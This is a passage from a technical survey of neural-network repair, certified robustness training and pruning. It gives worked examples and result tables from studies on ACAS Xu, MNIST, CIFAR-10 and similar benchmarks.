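Here θ contains the network's weights and constants, and J is a penalty for changing them, such as the training error or the distance from the original weights. The function s is negative exactly when an output violates the property. For robustness, s can be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

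The constraint applies to infinitely many inputs, so the repair loop enforces it on a finite but growing list of them. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds it to the list and retrains the network, searching for the weights with the lowest J that satisfy the property on every listed input. The verifier then checks the new network, and the loop ends when the verifier proves the property on all of D.

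If the loop ends and each retraining step found the best weights for its list, the repaired network has the lowest J of any network that satisfies the property on all of D. Any such network also satisfies the property on the list, so it can't have a lower J than the best network for the list. Real retraining usually finds only a local optimum, and the final network is then only a local optimum too.

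Whether the loop has to end depends on the model, the input set and the choice of counterexample:

| Model | Input set | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded, with flat sides | worst violation | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | worst violation, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst violation | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst violation | no |
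| Any of these | bounded or unbounded | any violation | no |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, and once a corner is on the list it can't be a counterexample again, so the repair loop must end. A neural network's worst violation can be anywhere in the set and can move after each repair, so this proof doesn't apply to networks.

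An example from Boetius and colleagues shows why an arbitrary counterexample may not be enough. The model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, the output must never be negative, and J is |θ|, so the solution is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1, and one repair solves the problem. A verifier that stops at any violation could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and the loop never ends.

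A small safety margin prevents this. If every repair must leave an output of at least 0.0001 on the listed inputs, θ rises by more than 0.0001 each time, and the loop ends within 10,000 repairs. Boetius and colleagues used a margin of this size in their neural-network experiments, which may help explain why they saw no sign of an endless loop.

They repaired four kinds of small network. For each, they compared a verifier that returned the worst violation with one that stopped at the first, and also tried running PGD until it found nothing more before calling the verifier:

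| Network | Repairs tried | Success, worst violation | Success, first violation | Success, PGD first | Median accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | no counterexamples found | 99.6% |
| MNIST, 8 convolutional filters and 80 neurons | 50 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 97.4–97.5% |
| Particle collisions, 20 neurons | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 89.8–90.2% |
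| Database index, 32 neurons | 50 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 90.0–90.9% |

The accuracy for ACAS Xu is the share of inputs, excluding counterexamples, on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. Finding the worst violation often reduced the number of repairs, but on the two larger kinds of network the extra search time usually outweighed that benefit. The failures came from timeouts or from retraining that could not remove all the listed counterexamples.

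The guarantees cover very different amounts of the input domain. For ACAS Xu, the repaired property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least recommended action in any situation where the other aircraft is distant and slow. For MNIST, each repair guarantees robustness only for 25 chosen training images at a radius of 0.03. The repairs did little harm to the original network's 97% accuracy, but the experiments don't show that any other image became robust.

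### Solving for the new weights

A repair tool can also calculate the smallest weight change that corrects an error. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) does this by holding constant an input that the network gets wrong and letting the weights of one layer vary. The values entering that layer are then known, so its weighted sums depend linearly on the weight changes. The result is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the weight changes, and a verifier can search it for a change that corrects the answer. A binary search over the permitted size of the changes finds the smallest one.

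In their example, the inputs are 3 and 4, and the hidden neurons are ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), which output 0 and 2. The score for label 1 is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for label 2 is the reverse, so the network picks label 2. If w₁ to w₄ are the changes to the hidden layer's weights, label 1 scores at least as high when

ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) ≥ ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

Lowering both of the second neuron's weights by 2/7 reduces its sum to 0. Both scores are then 0, which satisfies the condition because it allows a tie. For label 1 to score strictly higher, the first neuron has to become active, which requires a change of more than 5/7. The smallest repair often only just satisfies the condition, so a tiny change to the input could undo it. An engineer who wants a robust repair has to require a margin.

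Repairing a network on several faulty inputs requires a copy of the network for each input, which quickly makes the query too hard. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that this method could repair an ACAS Xu network on only three inputs, even after running for a few days. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended minimal repair to changes in several layers. NNrepair, described in *Prophecy* (2025), solves constraints to repair the last layer or an intermediate one.

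Sotoudeh and Thakur made the problem much easier by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the output, using those states instead of its own. Changing one layer's weights in the second copy never switches a neuron on or off, so the output depends linearly on the changes. A linear program can then find the smallest change that corrects the outputs for all the faulty inputs, or prove that no change to that layer will.

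The same method can correct infinitely many inputs on a line or a plane. The neurons' states divide the line or plane into pieces on which the network is linear, and if the output meets the constraints at the corners of a piece, it meets them throughout the piece. In practice, this works only in one or two dimensions because the number of pieces grows too fast with the number of dimensions. The method therefore can't repair robustness around an MNIST image, where all 784 pixels can vary.

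Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the faulty inputs. They tried two settings for fine-tuning on the image networks, and the table shows the one that lost less accuracy:

| Network and faulty inputs | Method | Similar errors corrected elsewhere | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, 727,626 parameters; 752 photographs | linear program | not measured | 5.3 points | 8 min |
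| | fine-tuning | not measured | 13.4 points | 153 min |
| MNIST, fully connected, 88,010 parameters; 100 lines from clear to foggy digits | linear program, layer 2 | accuracy on fog up 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 11 min |
| | fine-tuning | accuracy on fog up 60.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 s |
| ACAS Xu, 13,350 parameters; 10 planes | linear program, last layer | 94.7% | 0 | 21 s |
| | fine-tuning | 96.0% | 11.9 points | 78 min, unfinished |

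The linear program guarantees the right answer on every photograph, line or plane in the repair set. Fine-tuning sometimes corrected more errors elsewhere, but it was unreliable. With the other setting, it lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 31.4 points. The SqueezeNet comparison somewhat favours the linear program, because Sotoudeh and Thakur report its result for the layer where repair reduced accuracy on the test images the least.

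For ACAS Xu, the guarantee covers ten planes in a five-dimensional input space. The repaired network still violated the safety property on 290 of the 5,466 counterexamples outside those planes. A repair loop with a complete verifier can establish a property on the whole input space if the loop terminates.

Using two copies has another drawback, which an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur reveals. For inputs from 0 to 2, their network computes ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x). The repair has to bring the output at 0.5 down from −0.5 to between −1 and −0.8, and raise the output at 1.5 from −1 to between −0.2 and 0. The smallest repair changes the input's weight from 1 to 1.6 in one neuron and to about 2.13 in the other, while the switching points stay where they were. The new outputs are

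- −1.6x for x below 1
- 0.53x − 1 for x above 1

Both requirements hold, at −0.8 and −0.2. But at x = 1 the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47, whereas the output of an ordinary ReLU network never jumps. In a classifier, such a jump could create an adversarial example very close to a normal input, and testing accuracy on unaltered images might not reveal it.

More recent work uses bounds to extend guaranteed repair to regions with more dimensions. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as gender. ProF first retrains the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values. It then encloses those values in linear bounds and solves a mixed-integer program for new weights in the last layer. The repaired network provably gives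 the same decision to everyone in a set of similar people around each repaired example. Unlike the method with two copies, ProF doesn't have to enumerate the linear pieces. Across four datasets, it improved fairness by an average of 95.9%, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method. The sets can also allow small changes to the other attributes, so the approach might suit adversarial robustness, but these experiments concern fairness.

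Other repair tools aim to reduce failures without providing a proof. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) defines success as a violation rate below a threshold with a limited loss of accuracy. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairing three layers of an MNIST network raised its accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 97.7% to 97.0%. A stronger attack could still succeed against the repaired network.

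A proof of repair can also fail when the new weights are rounded for storage. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools generally search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. Rounding is especially likely to break a minimal repair that only just meets its constraints, so the engineer should verify the network again after rounding.

### Counterexamples from a verifier or an attack

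A verifier's counterexamples would be worth the computation they take in training if they produced better networks than an attack's counterexamples. The experiments by Boetius and colleagues come close to a direct comparison. On MNIST, repair succeeded in all 50 cases both with the verifier alone and with PGD going first, and median accuracy was 97.5% and 97.4% respectively. Starting with PGD was the fastest method in 70% of the cases, and the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. But PGD takes many steps, so the results may not apply to a fast single-step attack. The verifier also completed every repair, including those that started with PGD, and the comparison didn't measure robustness on other images. The experiments therefore show that PGD can save time, but not which counterexamples produce better networks.

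Carlini and colleagues' measurements suggest that, for images, exact counterexamples would have only a small advantage over those from a strong attack, which came within about 12% of the minimum distortion on average. A weak attack is a worse substitute, and they cite earlier work showing that networks trained against a single-step attack can remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Attacks are also faster than verifiers. If a verifier needed one second per image, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost 17 hours.

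On ACAS Xu, however, PGD generally found no counterexamples, although every network in the experiment violated the property. A repair that relied on PGD alone would generally have had no counterexamples to work from. A practical repair loop can therefore use attacks while they succeed and call a verifier when they fail.

### The property chosen for retraining

Retraining also requires a choice of property, and this choice strongly affects what a verifier can later prove. Casadio and colleagues compared four properties for all inputs x′ within a distance ε of an image x:

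- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the correct class's probability stays above a threshold, here 0.52.
- Standard robustness: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, so the output changes by at most a fixed amount.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖, so the output changes by at most L times the change in the input.

They trained fully connected networks with 30 hidden neurons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on German traffic signs. Apart from a baseline with ordinary training, each network had an additional penalty for violating one property on examples that PGD found. The verifier Marabou then checked 200 test images per dataset at a radius of 0.1. Each cell gives the proven share for clothing, then for traffic signs:

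| Property used in training | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Strong classification | 2.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Standard | 2.0% / 3.0% | 65.8% / 24.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% / 4.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 0% / 0% |

Larger versions of the baseline, with 100 hidden neurons, correctly classified 88.2% of the clothing images and 92.4% of the traffic signs. A network can therefore have high test accuracy but almost no provable robustness. Random sampling would not have exposed the problem either, since it found violations of standard and strong classification robustness in fewer than 2% of samples.

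Training for Lipschitz robustness gave the best results for both of the other properties, though no image satisfied Lipschitz robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property makes a weaker one easier to prove. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, which explains the direction of the effect. But the constants they chose also contributed. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz condition limited the output change to 1, while the standard condition allowed a change of up to 10. A fairer comparison would have trained the standard network with δ = 1 as well.

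The loose limit also explains why 65.8% of the clothing images could satisfy standard robustness while only 2.0% provably kept their label. A limit of δ = 10 guarantees the label only where the winning score leads by more than 20. An engineer who needs stable labels should check labels directly, or choose δ to match the leads the network produces.

The Lipschitz penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on the larger networks. Accuracy was 86.6% on clothing and 93.1% on traffic signs, compared with 85.1% and 83.5% after standard adversarial training. Yet even the best small network provably kept its label on only about a third of the clothing images and fewer than one in twenty traffic signs. All the retraining used individual examples from an attack, which leave the rest of each neighbourhood unchecked, whereas training on bounds accounts for the whole neighbourhood.

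## Training a network against bounds on its worst case

Training normally adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels. Robust training instead aims at the largest loss that an attacker could cause. For images x with labels y, the goal is to

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), with the maximum taken over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

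For classifiers, L is usually the cross-entropy loss. If dᵢ is the score of wrong class i minus the score of the correct class, then

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(dᵢ))

This is close to 0 when the correct class has a large lead, and above ln 2 (about 0.69) whenever a wrong class is ahead.

Computing the maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and a training run would have to do it millions of times. Training methods therefore approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input that an attack finds, which may not be the worst one. Certified training in its original form uses a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, which no allowed input can exceed:

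loss at the attack's input ≤ worst loss ≤ loss from bounds

Training a network to lower a loss computed from bounds limits its worst-case loss, whereas lowering the loss on inputs found by an attack may leave a worse input undiscovered. However, the bounds overestimate the worst case, and training the network to satisfy them may reduce its accuracy.

### One step of interval training

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods. An interval has a centre μ and a radius r, and a layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

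μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then applies to both ends of each interval. This takes about as long as evaluating the network twice, once with the absolute weights, as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, point out. To get the interval loss, the training program inserts the upper limit of each dᵢ into the formula for L.

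In a simple example, a network has one input x and two scores, ReLU(w₁x) for the correct class and ReLU(w₂x) for the wrong one, with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2. A training example has x = 0.5, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The correct score is then between 1.6 and 2.4, and the wrong one between 0.8 and 1.2. The wrong score minus the correct one, d, equals −2x, which never exceeds −0.8, so the worst loss is 0.37. Interval bounds are calculated for each score separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x. They therefore guarantee only that d is at most 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51.

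Gradient descent now changes the weights to reduce this loss. The upper limit of d is 0.6w₂ − 0.4w₁, and the loss falls about 0.40 times as fast as the limit. With a step size of 1, w₁ rises by 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and w₂ falls by 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. The limit drops to −0.61 and the loss to 0.43.

Adversarial training would evaluate both scores at x = 0.4, then raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. The interval step reduces the sum, which shrinks the radius of d, 0.1(w₁ + w₂). The true worst case here depends only on w₁ − w₂, so interval training also penalizes the looseness of its own bounds. This extra constraint can reduce accuracy.

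In deep networks, the looseness of interval bounds multiplies from layer to layer. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reports that most linear and convolutional layers widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. The bounds are especially loose early in training, and *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on the interval loss alone often diverges. Developers usually start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually, and some also mix in the ordinary loss.

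### Linear bounds for the final scores

CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, tightens the bounds on the final scores. It first passes intervals forward to get limits l and u on every neuron's weighted sum z. It then works backwards from the scores and encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α is 1 if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise. At each neuron, the sign of the weight that follows determines which line gives a valid bound. Once the method has replaced every ReLU, each score difference has a bound that is linear in the input, so the bound's extreme value is easy to calculate. In the example both neurons are stable, so CROWN-IBP keeps d = 2x − 4x = −2x and finds the exact limit, −0.8.

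Computing linear bounds for every layer would be far too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP computes them only for the final scores, so the backward pass takes roughly the time of one ordinary evaluation per class. During training, the loss usually shifts from the linear bounds to plain intervals. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 54.0% at a radius of 2/255, compared with 44.1% for earlier interval training. At 8/255, they reached 33.1%.

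### A small box around an adversarial example

Müller and colleagues tightened the bounds by computing them over a smaller region. Their method, SABR, runs a PGD attack and places a box of radius λε around the adversarial example, with λ between 0 and 1. It moves the box if necessary to keep it within the allowed region, then computes the interval loss on the box alone. With λ = 1 this is ordinary interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

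With λ = 0.2, the box in the example has a radius of 0.02. The attack finds x = 0.4, and SABR moves the centre to 0.42. On the interval from 0.40 to 0.44, d is at most 0.88 − 1.60 = −0.72, which gives a loss of 0.40. This is much closer to the true worst loss of 0.37 than the bound of 0.51 from the whole region.

Here the box contains the worst input, so the SABR loss is still an upper bound. In general the attack can miss the worst input, and the loss on the box may then be lower than the worst loss. A low SABR loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to check the whole region around each test image after training. Interval bounds are usually too weak for this when λ is small, so Müller and colleagues used a verifier based on branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their network reached a clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images) of 79.2%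 and a certified accuracy of 62.8%. The best earlier interval-trained network had reached 66.8% and 52.9%.

MTL-IBP, another widely used method, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α)·(loss at the attack's input) + α·(interval loss)

The weight α depends strongly on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. This loss isn't a sound bound either, so the network also needs to be checked with a verifier after training.

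Set-based training tries to avoid slow verification by producing a network that a fast verifier can prove robust without any case splits. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) enclose the network's possible outputs in a zonotope, which fits them more tightly than a box. They assign a gradient to every point in the zonotope, whereas other methods compute one gradient from a single worst case. These gradients pull the points towards the zonotope's centre, so each training step directly shrinks the set of possible outputs while also moving it towards the correct answer.

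### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter bounds often don't produce better networks, even though they approximate the worst loss more closely. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tuned eight training methods under the same conditions on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP achieved a higher certified accuracy than interval training at 2/255 (57.1% versus 56.0%) but a lower one at 8/255 (32.6% versus 35.3%).

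*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. Gradient descent works best if a small change in the weights causes a small, predictable change in the loss. Interval bounds behave this way, but CROWN's bounds can jump because the slope α switches between 0 and 1. If a neuron's sum ranges from −1 to 0.99, for example, the lower line is flat at 0. If a small weight change then raises the upper limit to 1.01, the lower line becomes z itself, and its value at z = −1 falls from 0 to −1. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Zonotope bounds don't jump, but on an MNIST network they were so sensitive to the weights, even early in training, that training with them also went poorly.

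Zhang and colleagues suspected instead that the linear bounds were constraining the network too much. In a small MNIST network trained entirely on these bounds, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then began to shrink as the radius increased, while the share of unproven images rose. The two explanations are compatible, since a training run that can't follow the loss smoothly may end up with small weights.

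Linear bounds are also not always tighter than interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with the interval loss at a radius of 0.3. Interval bounds then proved 89.3% of the test images robust, while CROWN proved only 34.7%, probably because the line z allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces and intervals exclude. Interval training adapts a network to the strengths of interval bounds, which another method may not share.

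These difficulties come from optimization, so better training procedures might overcome them. Balauca and colleagues have tried smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise, but according to Mao and colleagues, plain intervals remain the most effective bounds for training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certifiable with intervals are universal approximators, which doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable network. It also cites later proofs that interval certification has fundamental limits.

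### What the training does to the neurons

A neuron that is inactive on the whole region outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width and adds nothing to later ones. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to lower the interval loss. Müller and colleagues counted neuron states in CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2/255, averaged over all layers and test images:

| Training | Active on the unaltered image | Stably active | Stably inactive | Unstable |
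|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

Only unstable neurons require case splits, so the first two networks are far easier to verify. The true difference in unstable neurons is smaller than the table shows, because the counts rely on interval bounds, which are loose on the adversarially trained network. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by running 50 noisy copies of each image through MNIST networks and counting the neurons that switched. At a radius of 0.1, the interval-trained network still had only about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

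These neurons are stable only around one image, so an engineer can't simply delete 73% of the network.

Whether switching off many neurons wastes capacity, as researchers had assumed, depends on the radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than interval training and was slightly more accurate. At 0.3, it kept more neurons active than interval training and was again more accurate. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, which may be one reason they perform poorly there.

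### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results for ReLU networks come from training with an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a second network of the same architecture on a mixture of attack results and interval bounds, with a penalty that keeps the values in the second network's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. The table compares CC-Dist and its teachers with the CNN7 networks of Mao and colleagues, whose results fill the rows for ordinary training, interval training and MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes of photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

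| Images and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 91.3% | not reported | not reported |
| | adversarial (teacher) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2%* |
| | interval | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial (teacher) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0%* |
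| | interval | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary | 48.0% | not reported | not reported |
| | adversarial (teacher) | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4%* |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | adversarial (teacher) | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0%* |
| | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

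*First 500 test images only. These aren't fully representative: a CC-Dist network for ImageNet64 reached 5.6% on them and 14.0% on the full set.

At the small radii, CC-Dist mainly improves clean accuracy. At 8/255, there has been little progress. CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 33.1% in 2019, and the best ReLU result in De Palma's comparison is 35.5%. SortNet, an architecture whose outputs can't change faster than its inputs, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% and a clean accuracy of 54.8%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

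A single pair of clean and certified accuracies can misrepresent a method, because its settings determine how much clean accuracy it trades for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best available trade-offs, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. Older methods did better than their reputation. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained almost 6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best published results. At 8/255, all four methods compared performed similarly, and each, including plain interval training, provided some of the best trade-offs. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP provided all of the best trade-offs. SABR generally had the higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin.

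Most published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose the settings using the same test images on which they report results. De Palma, for example, tuned on the evaluation sets. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, every method's trade-offs became worse.

The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, six certified training methods all failed to produce a proof for 452 of the 10,000 test images. Mao and colleagues calculated that there would be practically no such images if the methods' failures were independent.

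Verification often takes longer than training. On one graphics card, a CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 needed about 4.5 hours to train and an estimated 30 hours to verify on the full test set. Verification for ImageNet64 was estimated to take 14 days. A few hard images take up much of this time. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, which reduced verification time for their MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing the best trade-offs.

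### Is the proof worth the accuracy?

De Palma's teachers and students have the same architecture, so comparing them gives a fairly direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost in making a network provably robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the students are about 7 points less accurate than the teachers on unaltered images and 3 points less accurate under attack. At 8/255, the gaps are 23 and 5 points, and the student misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. In a system that attackers rarely target, those errors would far outnumber the attacks that the proofs rule out.

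The gap looks even wider when the comparison is with the strongest defences without proofs. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of strong attacks, the best CIFAR-10 networks had passed 70% accuracy under these attacks at 8/255 by 2024. Those networks are much larger than CNN7 and were trained on millions of additional generated images, so the gap isn't due to the proofs alone.

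Supporters of certified training reply that accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust. Zhang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have broken most defences that lacked proofs. At 2/255, the true share could in principle be anywhere from about 1% to 73% for the teacher, but only from 64% to 71% for its student. The teacher's true share is probably near the top of its range, since Carlini and colleagues found that a strong attack produced adversarial examples close to the minimum possible distance on average. But they tested ten images on small networks, and an engineer who has to rule out a failure can't rely on that result.

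*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is useful mainly as part of certified training, and that work on verifying finished networks alone is too narrow. The results for De Palma's teacher networks support this on CIFAR-10, where ten minutes of verification per image proved almost nothing. The TinyImageNet teacher is a partial exception, since verification succeeded for 17.4% of the images checked.

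Certified training can also help when nobody needs a proof. Adversarial training is much faster with a single-step attack than with PGD, but the single-step version is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist that attack while its accuracy under stronger attacks collapses to almost 0. De Palma and colleagues reproduced this with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy collapsed about halfway through 30 passes over the training data, and at 24/255 it collapsed by the third pass. Adding an interval term to the loss prevented the collapse at both radii. At 24/255, combining this term with a better single-step attack, which adds random noise, produced a network that resisted strong attacks better than one trained with five-step PGD, and each pass took less time.

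The interval term probably works by making the network closer to linear around each image, so that a single attack step points towards the worst input. Networks trained with more attack steps also had lower interval losses, even though they weren't trained to lower them. De Palma and colleagues obtained a similar effect with a simpler penalty, which passes the perturbation radius through the absolute values of the weights, ignores the ReLUs, and takes only one extra evaluation of the network. Strong ℓ1 regularization did not lower the interval loss by a comparable amount, so small weights alone don't explain the result.

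These benefits depend on the settings. On shallower networks with longer training, pure interval training beat ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at large radii. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned the interval term to maximize the number of proofs, accuracy under attack could fall well below that of single-step adversarial training. The benefits also depend on the baseline. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark at 8/255, SABR withstood attacks on 36.1% of images, slightly more than the 35.9% for PGD training. But De Palma's PGD-trained teacher, with the same CNN7 architecture, reached 41.6%, and its clean accuracy was 25 points higher than SABR's. At that radius, an engineer who doesn't need proofs is better off with well-tuned adversarial training.

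## Whether sparser networks are more robust or only easier to verify

Exact removal leaves a network's adversarial examples unchanged, so it can't make the network more robust, but it can make proofs easier to find. For example, α,β-CROWN proved 11 more properties on REDNet's reduced networks than on the originals, even though the originals also satisfied them.

Certified accuracy can therefore rise after simplification either because fewer images have adversarial examples nearby or because the verifier can now prove robustness that was already there. The difference may not matter to an engineer who only needs a certificate, but it matters to anyone who wants to use pruning as a defence.

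### The case for sparsity

The argument that pruning helps robustness is a chain of four claims:

1. Pruning reduces the size of the weights and the number of neurons that can switch.
2. Smaller weights and fewer switching neurons give a verifier tighter bounds.
3. With tighter bounds, the verifier proves more images robust.
4. A network with more provably robust images is more robust.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that setting a weight to 0 can only shrink the radius |W|r in interval arithmetic, which tightens the bounds. Pruning may also reduce the number of unstable neurons.

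Pruning can narrow the range of a neuron's weighted sum without making the neuron stable. Take a neuron with the weighted sum x − y − 0.5, where x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum ranges from −0.7 to −0.3, so the neuron is stably inactive. Removing the weight on y halves the width of the range but moves it to between −0.1 and 0.1, which makes the neuron unstable. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also notes that sparse weights need not produce stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks. Retraining after pruning can also enlarge the remaining weights.

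Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove a theorem about weight size in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards to control something such as a simulated robot. An attacker can change each value that the network observes by up to ε. The theorem limits the reward that the attacker can take away to

α·c·L·ε

where α and c depend on the task and the type of network output. L is a product with one factor per layer, which depends on the absolute values of the layer's weights. Setting a weight to 0 never increases L, so it never increases the limit.

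But L is only an upper bound on the network's sensitivity to its input, and the true sensitivity can rise while L falls. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so no attacker can affect it. Setting the second neuron's outgoing weight to 0 leaves ReLU(x), which changes with x. L falls from 2 to about 1.4, but the true sensitivity rises from 0 to 1. Pruning can therefore hurt robustness, despite the paper's title. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that further training can raise it.

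The same example contradicts a lemma in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025). According to the lemma, replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope 1 or less never increases a network's sensitivity around an input. In the example, replacing the second ReLU with a line of slope 0 increases the sensitivity from 0 to 1. The lemma probably holds only for computed bounds on sensitivity.

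The claim that more proofs mean a more robust network also fails, because proofs give only a lower limit:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose certified accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while accuracy under attack stays at 70%. True robust accuracy lies between the two, so it may have been 65% all along. Robustness has certainly improved only if the new certified accuracy is higher than the old accuracy under attack, and it has certainly fallen if the new accuracy under attack is lower than the old certified accuracy. In all other cases, the conclusion depends on how close the attack comes to finding every adversarial example. A complete verifier can narrow the range from both sides, since its proofs raise the lower limit and its counterexamples reduce the upper limit.

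### Training networks for the verifier

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be both robust and easy to verify, an approach they call co-design. They began with adversarial training and added four measures one at a time:

- ℓ1 regularization.
- Weight pruning, which sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to 0.
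- ReLU pruning, which replaces a neuron with 0 if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and with its weighted sum if fewer than 10% leave it inactive.
- A penalty on unstable neurons, called RS loss.

For a neuron whose weighted sum lies between l and u, the RS loss is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

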